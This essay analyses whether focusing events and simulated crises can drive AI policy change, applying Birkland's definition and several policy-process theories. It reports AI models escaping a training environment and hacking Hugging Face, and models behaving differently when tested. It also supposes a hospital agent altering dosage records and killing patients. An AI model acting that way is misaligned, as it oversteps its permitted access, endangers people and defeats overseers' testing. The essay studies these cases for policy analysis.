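# Whether focusing events and simulated shocks can produce real policy change on AI risk

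## What counts as a focusing event, a simulated shock and a policy change

In the study of public policy, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at about the same time, such as an oil spill or an earthquake. The idea matters to people who work on AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Many of them doubt that governments will restrict the technology until something frightening happens. Some try to create that alarm in advance with crisis exercises, demonstrations and written scenarios. The practical questions are whether a disaster must happen before governments act on AI, and whether a simulated one could serve instead.

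Some people inside the industry hold the pessimistic answer to the first question. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that the head of one AI company told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that this was the best case, since the alternative was something larger and irreversible. This is hearsay about what one unnamed executive expects, not evidence of how governments behave. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on how outsiders can influence Washington, makes the point more generally by quoting the economist Milton Friedman: "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." The essay accepts this "at about 90% strength" and cites the Patriot Act of 2001, the bank rescue of 2008 and the income support of the COVID-19 pandemic. One reader replied that the Trump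 administration had made many radical changes without a crisis. The disagreement can't be settled until both sides use the same definitions of "crisis" and "real change".

### Birkland's definition

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely. It could refer to a disaster, to a symbol that caught on, or to something that a policymaker had personally lived through. The policy scholar Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, his 1997 book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed it to something a researcher can measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his wording in full. Taken apart, it requires that an event be

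- sudden;
- relatively rare;
- harmful, or a sign of possible future harm;
- concentrated, so that the harm falls or could fall on a definable area or "community of interest", a group with a common stake and not necessarily a common address;
- news to policymakers and the public "virtually simultaneously".

The last part matters because officials who learn of a problem weeks before everyone else can prepare a response and decide how to present it, so the event is much less likely to catch them unprepared.

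These are the marks of a *potential* focusing event, because no one can know when an event happens how much attention it will draw. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises his earlier theory, Birkland (2019) concedes that the theory works only in retrospect and notes that his own studies looked for effects in the two years after an event. By that measure, the AI events of late 2026 can't be judged until late 2028. Birkland also proposes dropping Kingdon's symbols and personal experiences, because neither happens at a definite time and place. Another of his conditions bears directly on staged crises: the event must lie outside the control of the main actors in the field, so that they cannot gain an advantage by planning it beforehand, as they could with a protest rally.

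The definition is strict enough to exclude some very large events. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, applied it to COVID-19. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden for the United States, where the first case came three weeks after the first Chinese reports. It also had no definable location, and American health agencies had begun to act in early January 2020, well before most of the public had any reason to worry. Specialists disagree about the label, however, and a recent article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event. Congress enacted eleven related laws by mid-August, so an event that fails the definition may still lead governments to act. But research on oil spills and earthquakes is a doubtful guide to what will follow such an event.

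### Three AI examples against the definition

The table applies the five parts to an accident, a capability announcement (news that an AI system can do something it could not do before) and a gradual loss of jobs.

| Part of the definition | OpenAI models hack Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI finds weaknesses in cryptography, announced December 2026 | Gradual loss of jobs to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, counting from discovery | Only for the public | No |
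| Relatively rare | Yes at first, less so since | Yes | No, it is a continuing trend |
| Harmful or a sign of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentrated | Yes | Weakly | Only if it strikes one trade or region |
| Officials and public learn together | Probably | No | No |

The accident comes closest to being a focusing event. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article, adds that the models had broken out of their training environment during an exercise, and that the attack ran for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. The event counts as sudden only if judged by its discovery, because the attack itself was slow and silent. An oil spill from a grounded tanker does not pose this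 problem because people notice it quickly. Such accidents are also becoming less rare, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported further hacking incidents. The two companies knew first, but the simultaneity condition concerns officials and the public, and it holds if both learned from the disclosure.

The announcement fails on that point. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the findings over "recent months", had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had alluded to the discoveries in its own announcement on December 2. Officials therefore had time to prepare, and the main actors chose the date. Concentration is also doubtful, since nearly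 everyone relies on encryption. Much the same will be true of most capability announcements that a company makes about its own systems, because the company always knows first and, if it is responsible, tells the government before the public.

Gradual job loss is what Kingdon called an indicator, rather than an event. An indicator is a statistic that worsens until somebody can claim that a problem exists, and Birkland gives the unemployment rate as an example. Readers of *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* argued over whether job loss could become an event. One imagined a private equity firm buying a famous company, firing 90% of the staff and declaring that AI would replace them, which would tie the trend to a specific date, company and group of people. Another thought it equally likely that automated firms would quietly outcompete the rest, with no single incident for the press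 to cover. The first scenario would meet most of the definition of a focusing event and the second only the harm criterion, although both might eliminate the same number of jobs. DeLeo and colleagues propose that indicators and events lie on a continuum, so a statistic that worsens within weeks or a few months can attract attention much as a disaster does. A fast enough collapse in employment in one profession might qualify on those terms.

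### Real, amplified and simulated shocks

"Shock" is a broader term than "focusing event". It covers anything, inside or outside a policy field, that disrupts the beliefs, resources or priorities of the people in that field, such as a recession or a swing in public opinion. For AI, it helps to separate shocks by how they relate to the facts.

A real shock is one that happened and that people describe more or less as it was. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example.

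An amplified shock is a real event whose scale or meaning people exaggerate. The cryptography findings are a likely case. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets and ended with the Trump administration and the AI companies issuing statements to calm fears about encryption. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Outsiders can't be sure the fears were excessive, because the parties that said so also controlled what outsiders could learn about the findings.

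A simulated shock is a crisis that somebody stages or imagines. In the interview with Gilman, Russell imagines a cyberattack that brings down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, and people die because hospitals and deliveries of medicine stop working. A tabletop exercise, in which officials play out their decisions in such a crisis, is a more elaborate simulated shock. In September 2026, around 30 robots chanted for regulation outside Poland's Digital Affairs Ministry, as Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported. This was a staged protest but not a simulated shock, because it did not act out a crisis.

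An openly simulated shock cannot be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Its organisers plan it, its participants know about it before the public does, and it inflicts no harm, although it may well reveal the possibility of harm. Friedman's "perceived" crisis does not cover it either, because that phrase describes a crisis people believe is real, and participants in an exercise know it is simulated. If simulated shocks change policy, they must do so in some other way, such as by preparing officials or circulating proposals.

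### Coalitions, subsystems and learning

Shocks act on people who already have views and allies. The standard vocabulary for describing this comes from the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework*, by Weible and Nohrstedt, summarises it.

A *policy subsystem* consists of the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. The American subsystem for frontier AI (the most capable models) includes legislators, Commerce Department officials, companies, researchers, campaigners and journalists. An *advocacy coalition* is a group within a subsystem whose members share basic policy beliefs and coordinate to turn them into policy. Two organisations that want the same law but never adjust their behaviour to each other are not a coalition.

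*Policy core beliefs* are a coalition's basic positions on its own subject, such as whether frontier AI needs binding limits. They fall between general moral and political convictions, which hardly ever change, and narrow "secondary" beliefs about technique, which change most easily. *Policy-oriented learning* is a lasting change in beliefs or intentions about a policy problem or its solution that comes from experience or new information. By this definition, a coalition that has only become better at defeating its opponents' bills has also learned. Cross-coalition learning, which is the kind people usually hope for after a disaster, happens when members of one coalition revise their beliefs in response to evidence or argument from another.

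A new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues observe that such laws often just send more money to existing programmes. They found that the pandemic laws of 2020 dealt almost entirely with relief and response, and did not change institutions to prevent another pandemic.

### What counts as policy change

Most disagreement about whether shocks "work" comes from people looking at different outcomes. Four need separating, and together they form a ladder.

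- **Attention:** officials, legislators or the press take up the problem.
- **Proposal:** somebody with standing puts forward a specific measure, such as a bill or a draft rule.
- **Adoption:** a body with authority formally approves it.
- **Enforcement:** officials apply the rule, and those it covers comply or face consequences.

Research on policymaking supports keeping these apart. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews several decades of this research and treats agenda setting, policy adoption and implementation as distinct phases with different obstacles. In one model it reviews, a window for drafting a proposal comes before a separate window for deciding on it, and vetoes and party numbers matter more in the second. An issue can stall at any point. For example, school shootings in the United States regularly reach the top of the agenda but, as DeLeo and colleagues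 note, seldom lead to policy change.

The AI debate has produced plenty of attention and proposals, which both fall short of policy change. After the Hugging Face incident, some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs, which counts as attention. Common Dreams reported that the British MP Alex Sobel unveiled a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that could disempower state authorities, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a similar bill in the United States. These bills are proposals, and if proposals counted as policy change, almost any frightening month would appear to have produced it.

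Rules also differ in force. A binding rule carries a legal duty, while a voluntary one lasts only as long as those who made it choose to keep it. According to Gilman, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because testing had shown the model's capacity for cyberattacks. The order was binding, but it applied to only one company, and the government lifted it a couple of weeks later. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in a non-binding statement to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and that promise may outlast the order. Anyone who claims that a shock "produced regulation" should therefore specify both whether the rule is binding and how durable it is.

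Policy changes also differ in depth. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, distinguishes the goals of a policy, the instruments that serve them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its weekly amount. Hall calls raising the amount a first order change, and replacing the pension with another instrument for the same goal a second order change. A third order change, which is rare, alters the goals as well as the instruments and settings. Hall's example is Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s. In AI policy, lowering the size at which a model falls under a testing rule would be a first order change, and replacing company self-testing with government licences would be a second order change. A government that switched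 its goal from speeding up AI development to holding it back would be making a third order change.

Weible and Nohrstedt use a simpler distinction between "major" change in the core of a subsystem's policy and "minor" change in its secondary parts. This does not match Hall's scheme exactly. A licensing system that covered every frontier developer would be second-order change for Hall because the goal of safe development would stay the same. It could well be major change in the coalition framework because it would reshape the whole field.

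### What was already coming

A law passed after an event might have passed without it. The best check is to look at what advocates or officials had drafted before the event and whether the draft was advancing.

The effect of the focusing event differed in three American cases. The growth of nuclear power in the United States had largely ended before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although many people believe the accident ended it. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, which found that the closed circle of officials promoting the industry had collapsed by 1974 and that the civilian nuclear option was practically dead by then. The Patriot Act passed the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many, and perhaps most, of its provisions for years, but they had not become law before the attacks, so the event plausibly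 explains the timing and much less of the content. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The strongest reason to think the accident made a difference is that the Act followed a long legislative deadlock.

An event may still have mattered even if a draft of the policy already existed. Judging its effect requires knowing whether the draft was already advancing and how the adopted text differs from it. The cryptography findings allow an unusually direct comparison, at least for Anthropic's and OpenAI's own conduct. The post-quantum standards already existed, and both companies already planned to adopt them several years later. After the discovery, they kept the plan but moved the date to the first half of 2027.

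## How theories of the policy process connect shocks to change

Anthropic and OpenAI could bring forward their own switch to new cryptography because each company makes that decision for itself. A binding rule for every frontier developer has to overcome opponents, who will still be there after an accident. Theories of the policy process try to explain what has to happen between an event and a new rule. Researchers often leave this link vague. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies and found an explicit definition of "crisis" in only about a third of the cases it coded. It names three major theories that treat crises as catalysts. The advocacy coalition framework is about organised groups with durable beliefs, Kingdon's multiple streams is mainly about timing, and punctuated equilibrium is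 about attention.

### The advocacy coalition framework

The framework holds that people interpret news through three layers of belief: general values (the "deep core"), the policy core and secondary beliefs about details. A supporter and an opponent of AI limits can therefore both become more confident after reading the same accident report. One of the framework's hypotheses, listed by Weible and Nohrstedt, is that people give up secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in their policy core. On this view, an opponent of licensing would accept a shorter deadline for reporting accidents before accepting licences.

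Beliefs also distort how opponents see one another. The framework uses the idea from psychology that people remember losses better than gains to predict that they will exaggerate both the power and the malice of the other side. Sabatier and his colleagues named this the "devil shift". It helps hold coalitions together, because people who overestimate a threat also overestimate the harm of doing nothing about it. The framework predicts that alliances in a major controversy will stay fairly stable for a decade or so, although studies have found both stability and defections. It also predicts that leaders of groups that exist for a cause will have less room to change position than leaders of groups that exist for material interests. If that is right, an AI trade association could accept a deal that paired a testing rule with protection from lawsuits more easily than a campaign group could.

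The original version of the framework held that major policy change required a significant disturbance from outside the subsystem. This is close to Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change. In 2007, Sabatier and Weible expanded the framework to include four paths to major policy change.

- An external event happens outside the subsystem's territory or subject. For American AI policy, a recession or a war would qualify.
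- An internal event happens inside it, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. People in the subsystem have more influence over such events, so they attract more of the blame.
- Learning changes policy when a dominant coalition revises its own beliefs or when opponents learn from each other.
- Negotiated agreement becomes most likely in a hurting stalemate, when both sides find the status quo unacceptable and have nowhere else to win.

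Weible and Nohrstedt revise the hypothesis accordingly, making at least one of these paths "necessary, but not sufficient" for change in the core of a policy. A disaster is then no longer required, since opponents could in principle agree on AI licensing through learning or bargaining alone. The revision also makes the "necessary" half very hard to refute, because some event, lesson or bargain precedes almost every law. A companion hypothesis is easier to refute and therefore more useful. Under it, the core of a policy will not change significantly while the coalition that introduced it remains in power, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. For example, an American state committed to light regulation of AI could keep its approach through several accidents until a federal statute overrode it.

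An event leads to policy change by shifting what each coalition can do. Weible and Nohrstedt list six resources: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters ready to mobilise, money and skilful leadership. A fatal AI accident could bring supporters of limits a sympathetic public, company records disclosed in court, and donors who had ignored the subject. They would still need a venue, meaning a body with the authority to act. If Congress is closed to them, they can try a state legislature, a regulator or the courts.

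After a shock, a coalition still has to exploit the opening, and one with no allies in office may be unable to do so, however shocking the event. The dominant coalition starts with an advantage because it already holds legal authority, and it might offer a modest reform to head off a larger one. How coalitions exploit these openings is the least developed part of the advocacy coalition framework, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that it is "largely unknown" in theoretical terms.

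### When opponents learn from each other

Learning within a coalition tends to reinforce its members' existing beliefs, according to the research that Weible and Nohrstedt review. The framework sets out conditions for learning between coalitions, and a dispute over AI may or may not meet them.

Coalitions are more likely to learn from each other when conflict between them is intermediate. When there is little conflict, they are busy with other things, and when there is a great deal, they spend their effort defending themselves. Both sides also need the technical resources to argue with each other, and the dispute should not set one side's policy core against the other's. A proposal to ban superintelligence does set them against each other, so the framework gives little reason to expect learning there. Learning is more likely on the question of who tests a model before release, because supporters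 of limits may regard independent testing as essential, while a company that already accepts testing may regard the choice of tester as a detail. An accident could help by drawing attention to an issue that both sides had neglected, or hurt by hardening a dispute that was already bitter.

Learning is more likely on questions with accepted data and theory than on questions of judgement. Both coalitions can check whether a model can break into a test network, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a much more capable successor would resist human control. The framework also expects more learning about natural systems than about social ones, because rivers and fish stocks do not act strategically and researchers can run controlled experiments on them. AI has features of both. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times under identical conditions, but a model may behave differently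 when it detects a test, and companies choose which results to publish.

The coalitions also need a forum that follows professional norms and has enough prestige that professionals from both sides feel obliged to take part. A congressional hearing is prestigious enough, but party politics governs the questioning. Companies can skip an academic workshop without consequence, even though it follows professional norms. An accident inquiry run by engineers could meet both conditions if developers had to hand over their records.

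Even when neither side changes its position, evidence can influence policy through brokers, whose main concern is to keep conflict tolerable and find a reasonable solution. For example, test results on cyberattacks could affect policy by persuading an undecided committee chair, even if they didn't persuade an industry lobbyist.

Support for these ideas is mixed. Researchers have tested the ones on conflict and forums most often and the ones on natural systems and brokers least. In a study of Danish pharmacy policy, Larsen and colleagues found opponents learning from each other on secondary matters, as the framework predicts, but also on the policy core, which it does not predict. Learning is also harder to turn into policy change when the people who learn are not the people who decide. Dunlop and Radaelli (2017) argue in *Learning in the bath-tub* that an organisation's learning is not simply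 the sum of what individuals learn, because groups and institutions have their own ways of adopting or discarding lessons. For example, a company's safety researchers could leave an inquiry convinced by its findings while the company's lobbying stayed the same.

### Multiple streams

Kingdon's theory gives less weight to fixed alliances and more to coincidence. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe three processes, or streams, that run separately and at different speeds. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one subject to another. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals and slowly revise them. The politics stream contains elections, changes of government, interest-group pressure and what officials take to be the national mood. A policy window opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and those in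 office have the motive and opportunity to adopt it.

A solution usually has to exist before the problem appears, because attention moves too fast for anyone to design a serious one afterwards. Kingdon called this preparatory work "softening". Over months or years, advocates adjust a proposal until specialists think it would work, its cost looks tolerable, it fits the values of the people who deal with the subject, and politicians might accept it. Policy entrepreneurs, the people who invest effort in a favoured proposal, then wait for a problem to attach it to. They could attach a proposal for licensing AI developers to a cyberattack, a fatal accident or a wave of job losses, although it was not designed for all three.

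Sudden events have a limited role in Kingdon's theory. Most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them, and Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold attention unless it reinforced a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Years of warnings about AI could therefore matter even if they produced no law at the time, because they would affect which problem people thought a later accident illustrated. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

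Kingdon wrote about how issues reach the agenda in Washington, which covers only the early stages of policymaking. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes a later extension of his theory to adoption. Once an issue is on the agenda, a politician with a formal position, such as a minister, takes over the proposal and assembles a majority for it through concessions, package deals and sometimes manipulation. An AI bill can therefore reach the agenda but fail to be adopted, or pass only after heavy changes. The theory also needs adjusting outside the United States, because parties matter more in parliamentary systems and autocracies respond to problems more selectively unless the ruler's survival is at stake.

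Critics have long complained that words like "stream" and "window" let scholars tell a plausible story about any decision after it is made. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg reply that the theory now has explicit hypotheses and better measures, but acknowledge that most applications are still case studies.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the premise that governments receive far more information about problems than their leaders can handle. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) treats the setting of priorities as a matter of how governments process that information. Leaders concentrate on a few urgent subjects and leave the rest to officials who follow standard procedures. Those officials may lack the authority to make an important decision when one becomes necessary (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont 2025, *Policymaking in times of crisis*).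 Problems can therefore grow for years without a proportionate response.

Stability also suits the people who control a neglected subject. A policy monopoly is a small group of officials and interests that dominates an issue and how others understand it, like the group that promoted nuclear power in the United States until about 1974. A shock can break the monopoly by drawing in outsiders. New committees claim the subject, their hearings attract more participants, and each addition makes the next more likely. Policy then changes a lot in a short time. The response can be too small for years and then possibly too large.

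A shock does not always break a monopoly. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont introduce a collection of 14 studies in which crises often led to symbolic measures or reinforced existing arrangements. In one, Spaitzman and Gilad examined more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings and found that prime ministers rarely made last-minute changes to the agenda during national crises, because the agenda was part of the bargain between coalition parties. In another, Shafi and Mallinson studied 80 countries and found that COVID-19 policies changed as abruptly in federal and multi-party systems as in others, although the theory had led them to expect a difference. Both findings suggest that the theory describes the general pattern of change better than it predicts what one government will do after one event.

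### One accident, three theories

To see where the theories differ, suppose that an AI agent orders and schedules medicines for American hospitals. It alters dosage records to clear a backlog of error messages, and 19 patients in 11 hospitals die over a weekend. The agent runs on a frontier model. A bill to license the developers of such models has been in a Senate committee for two years, and both the committee's chair and the president oppose binding limits. A health regulator has a finished draft rule on certifying hospital software, and the regulator's junior staff have been receiving complaints about the agent for 18 months.

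Under the advocacy coalition framework, the deaths are an internal event for AI policy, so the developer and the officials who trusted it face blame. Supporters of licensing gain public sympathy, evidence from the agent's logs and perhaps new allies among nurses' unions and insurers. The two coalitions still disagree about whether the agent escaped control or the hospitals failed to check its work. Since opponents of binding limits control the committee and the White House, the framework points to secondary changes, such as a duty to report accidents. Licensing would have to wait until an election, a bargain with its opponents or a serious change in their views. Its supporters might meanwhile turn to the states.

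On Kingdon's account, the hospital software rule is the proposal most likely to succeed. It is ready, it fits a problem that people already recognise as patient safety, and politicians who dislike regulating AI in general can accept it with little difficulty. The licensing bill has a chance only if its sponsors can present the deaths as a failure of frontier models rather than of hospital procurement. They might narrow it to medical uses, or offer the chair a concession, such as a limit on state AI laws. If a war or a banking crisis dominates the news within a month, both proposals may fail.

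Punctuated equilibrium theory emphasizes the 18 months of complaints, when junior staff had the information but no authority to act on it, and their superiors were busy. The deaths suddenly bring the subject to the leadership's attention. Several committees then compete to hold hearings, and officials who had seen the technology as a way to save money come to see it as a danger to patients. Congress might ban autonomous agents from all of health care, including appointment systems that could never have altered a dose. Such a large change would be unsurprising under the theory, but the theory does not predict which measure would be adopted or guarantee that a large change will happen.

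| Theory | What to look at first | Period needed to judge | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy coalition framework | Who holds legal authority, and who gained resources | A decade or more | Congress adopts licensing while its opponents stay in power, with no change of mind and no bargain |
| Multiple streams | Which proposals were ready before the deaths | The months around the window | Congress adopts a major measure that nobody had prepared |
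| Punctuated equilibrium | How long leaders had neglected the subject | Decades, to compare bursts with quiet years | AI policy adjusts steadily as complaints accumulate |

The theories can all be partly right about the same accident. Neglect might explain why the complaints went unanswered, a ready draft might explain which rule passed, and the balance of coalitions might explain why that rule was weak. The theories conflict more seriously over the period in which to judge change. Birkland's two-year limit for an event's effects would capture a policy window but miss most of the change that the coalition framework tries to explain.

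### Learning how to win

The coalition framework counts a better strategy as learning, which makes it easy to mistake political skill for understanding of the problem. Trein and Vagionaki separate the two in *Learning Heuristics, Issue Salience and Polarization in the Policy Process*. They use "policy-oriented learning" in a narrower sense, for learning that aims to solve the problem, and "power-oriented learning" for learning that aims to gain or keep influence, whether or not the problem improves. After the hospital deaths, campaigners might discover that voters respond more to "patient safety" than to "superintelligence", and the committee chair might discover how to hold a hearing without taking the blame, but neither would know more about how to prevent further deaths.

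Trein and Vagionaki expect the balance between problem-solving and the pursuit of influence to depend on how prominent an issue is and how polarised the actors are. When the issue is prominent and the actors are close, problem-solving should dominate, though they may all make the same mistake. When the issue is obscure and the actors are polarised, the pursuit of influence should dominate. When the issue is prominent and the actors are polarised, they should pursue both aims "under stress" and bargain their way to piecemeal reform. When the issue is obscure and the actors are close, they have time to weigh both aims but may never act.

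The first wave of COVID-19 illustrates the argument that polarisation affects how countries respond to shocks. German parties broadly agreed on the response, and the country acted quickly and fairly coherently. In the United States, the federal government ignored early information and state policies diverged along party lines. The comparison doesn't test the argument, because the two countries differed in many other ways. If the argument is right, the level of polarisation over AI when an accident happens will matter as much as the number of people it harms.

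Trein's earlier *Median problem pressure and policy learning* looked at urgency instead. It compared social policy reforms in several European countries and concluded that problem-solving is most likely when a problem is serious enough that inaction is risky but not so pressing that governments must act at once. Germany, for example, tested minimum wages in particular sectors before it introduced a national one in 2015. Under low pressure, Denmark adopted a welfare reform in April 2004, although its trial ran until the end of 2005. Under the very high pressure of the financial crisis, Spain set up a scheme for the unemployed in 2011 even though earlier pilots had failed to get people back into lasting work.

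This exploratory comparison covers a few reforms, and the British cases fit it poorly. Britain also faced moderate pressure, but it introduced its minimum wage based on American experience, without running its own trials. Trein attributes the difference to Britain's majoritarian system, in which a government has less need to persuade others with evidence. His conclusion is also in some tension with his later work, in which a prominent problem can lead to problem-solving if the actors are not polarised. In both accounts, a larger shock does not reliably produce better learning. A catastrophe could make an AI law more likely but leave legislators less time to find out whether it would work.

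On balance, existing research weakly supports the same conclusion. In the cases where Capano and colleagues identified a crisis working through ideas, the main mechanism was framing (the contest over what an event means) in a little over 60% and learning in about a quarter. These figures reflect what scholars chose to study and report, so they don't estimate how often governments learn from crises.

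### When policy changes first

Learning about a problem may also have no effect on policy. In *When does policy learning lead to policy change?*, Plümer distinguishes between changes in beliefs, preferences and outputs, such as laws. An official may come to believe that medical AI agents are dangerous but still prefer voluntary standards, or may come to prefer a binding rule but fail to get it. A rule may also pass that does not match what officials learned. Plümer counts the result as "congruent" policy change only when all three change and are consistent with one another.

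In *Crisis, Learning and Policy Change in the European Union*, Kamkhaji and Radaelli (2016) argue that in an acute crisis governments may change policy before they understand the problem and learn from the change afterwards. They draw on psychological experiments in which a surprising link between a signal and an outcome leads people to respond quickly, with little conscious reasoning. They call this contingent learning, in which the surprise overrides earlier beliefs without revising them.

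Their case is the eurozone debt crisis. In December 2009, the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a budget deficit of 12.7% of GDP, more than twice the earlier figure. For several months, European governments behaved as though their usual procedure for excessive deficits, which began with a warning and ended in an agreed programme of cuts, were enough. Greece could still borrow. In January it sought €3–5 billion in a bond sale and received offers of roughly €25 billion. But by April and May, investors feared that it could not refinance the more than €8 billion of debt due on 19 May. A high deficit now meant a real risk of default, a connection that nobody had seen in the euro's first decade. Governments set aside the rule against bailing each other out and created a rescue fund. Kamkhaji and Radaelli cite research showing that leaders' core beliefs had not fundamentally changed.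 The sustained effort to explain and build on those decisions came in 2011 and 2012.

If this account is right, it counts against the coalition framework, which treats policy as the translation of the winning side's beliefs. A central rule gave way even though Angela Merkel remained German chancellor throughout. But Kamkhaji and Radaelli present their case as a "plausibility probe", which can show that a mechanism is feasible but not that it explains events better than its rivals. Hard bargaining could explain much of the same behaviour, with Germany holding out until the last moment to get better terms. The experiments also studied individuals, and in some cases animals, so applying their findings to 27 governments and a central bank is a considerable leap.

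For AI, the record would show whether policy change or learning came first. Suppose the president in the hospital case, still opposed to binding limits, suspends every medical agent within two days because nobody can say which ones are safe. An inquiry a year later finds that agents need human approval before they change a dose, and Congress makes that a permanent rule. Policy would then have changed first, with the suspension, and the permanent rule would have come from what officials learned afterward. If the inquiry's findings had persuaded officials before they suspended anything, the older account, in which learning causes change, would fit better.

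## The argument over AI warning shots

People who work on AI risk have mostly argued about shocks without using these theories. They call the event they expect a *warning shot*, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a later catastrophe seem credible. Persuading people to act is harder after a warning shot than after most focusing events, because they have to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet, from systems more capable than the one that failed. An oil spill, by contrast, can lead to a law against oil spills.

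### Why a warning shot might work

Part of the case is psychological. The essay *Warning Shots* begins with how its writer kept up an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test showed high triglycerides, and then changed almost immediately. The result added little to what the writer knew about the risk, but it made the consequences feel real. Some AI security experts expected governments to behave the same way. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that these experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create enough public pressure.

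An accident also makes a rule easier to defend. A legislator can justify the rule's definite burdens by pointing to a failure that has already happened, rather than to a possible harm that opponents can call speculation.

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* argues that congressional staff are easy to meet and often agree with what they hear, but wait for a crisis because they expect earlier efforts to fail. American lawmaking gives opponents so many chances to block a bill that inaction is the default, and a crisis gives everyone the same moment to act. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress took three weeks to approve a rescue fund about ten times larger than Lehman alone would have needed. The essay therefore advises advocates to publish predictions of crises alongside draft policies, and to say "Called it" when one arrives.

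Small accidents have sometimes worked as warning shots. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts how an early computer worm, not intended to cause harm, stunned the Pentagon's research agency and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The team helps organisations respond to attacks, but it does not oblige anyone to write safer software.

Preparing a plan before a crisis doesn't guarantee that policymakers will choose it, because other groups, including AI companies, can prepare plans too. A reader of the Friedman essay pointed out that a policymaker in a crisis will find plenty of prepared plans, from groups that differ widely in honesty and foresight.

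### Leicht's objections

*Against Wake-Up Calls*, by Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht, makes the best-developed case against relying on warning shots. Leicht starts with the example of the Maginot Line. France took German rearmament seriously and fortified its border, but this was the wrong defence, because the German army went around the fortifications in 1940.

One objection is that safeguards may remove small harms and leave large ones. As models become more capable, companies' safeguards replace the models' incompetence as the main obstacle to misuse. These safeguards stop amateurs first, so the people who get through are likely to be organised and determined, and may do damage in proportion to their effort. The public would then see very little harm followed by a great deal. This reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse of models that a company controls, and weaker for accidents and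 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Hugging Face breach was a medium-sized harm that began inside a developer's own testing, which is not the path Leicht described.

Near-misses are another problem because few reach the national news. A test may catch a dangerous model before release, for example, or a supplier may become suspicious just before shipping a pathogen that an AI agent ordered. If AI disasters become more likely over time but the visible ones don't become larger, the public will have little to react to until a major one happens. It may not hear of the near-misses at all. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents that stay within their own systems.

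Because nothing terrible happens in a near-miss, even a public one can be read as either a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People have drawn both conclusions from the nuclear close calls of the Cold War. Gwern's AI example is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Because Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, people treated it as a joke.

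Leicht also expects investigators to identify AI's role too late. In a major cyberattack, the blackouts and ransom demands come first, and investigators ask how the attackers wrote their software much later, if at all. Governments might meanwhile tighten security at power companies and leave AI developers alone. The policy window opens when the harm occurs, so a finding that arrives a year later may change nothing. The July 2026 breach was much quicker to explain. According to Willison, a software developer who tracked the disclosures, Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own system on July 21. But this was an easy case because the victim already knew that an AI agent had attacked it, and the company responsible came forward, which a criminal group running a downloaded model would not do.

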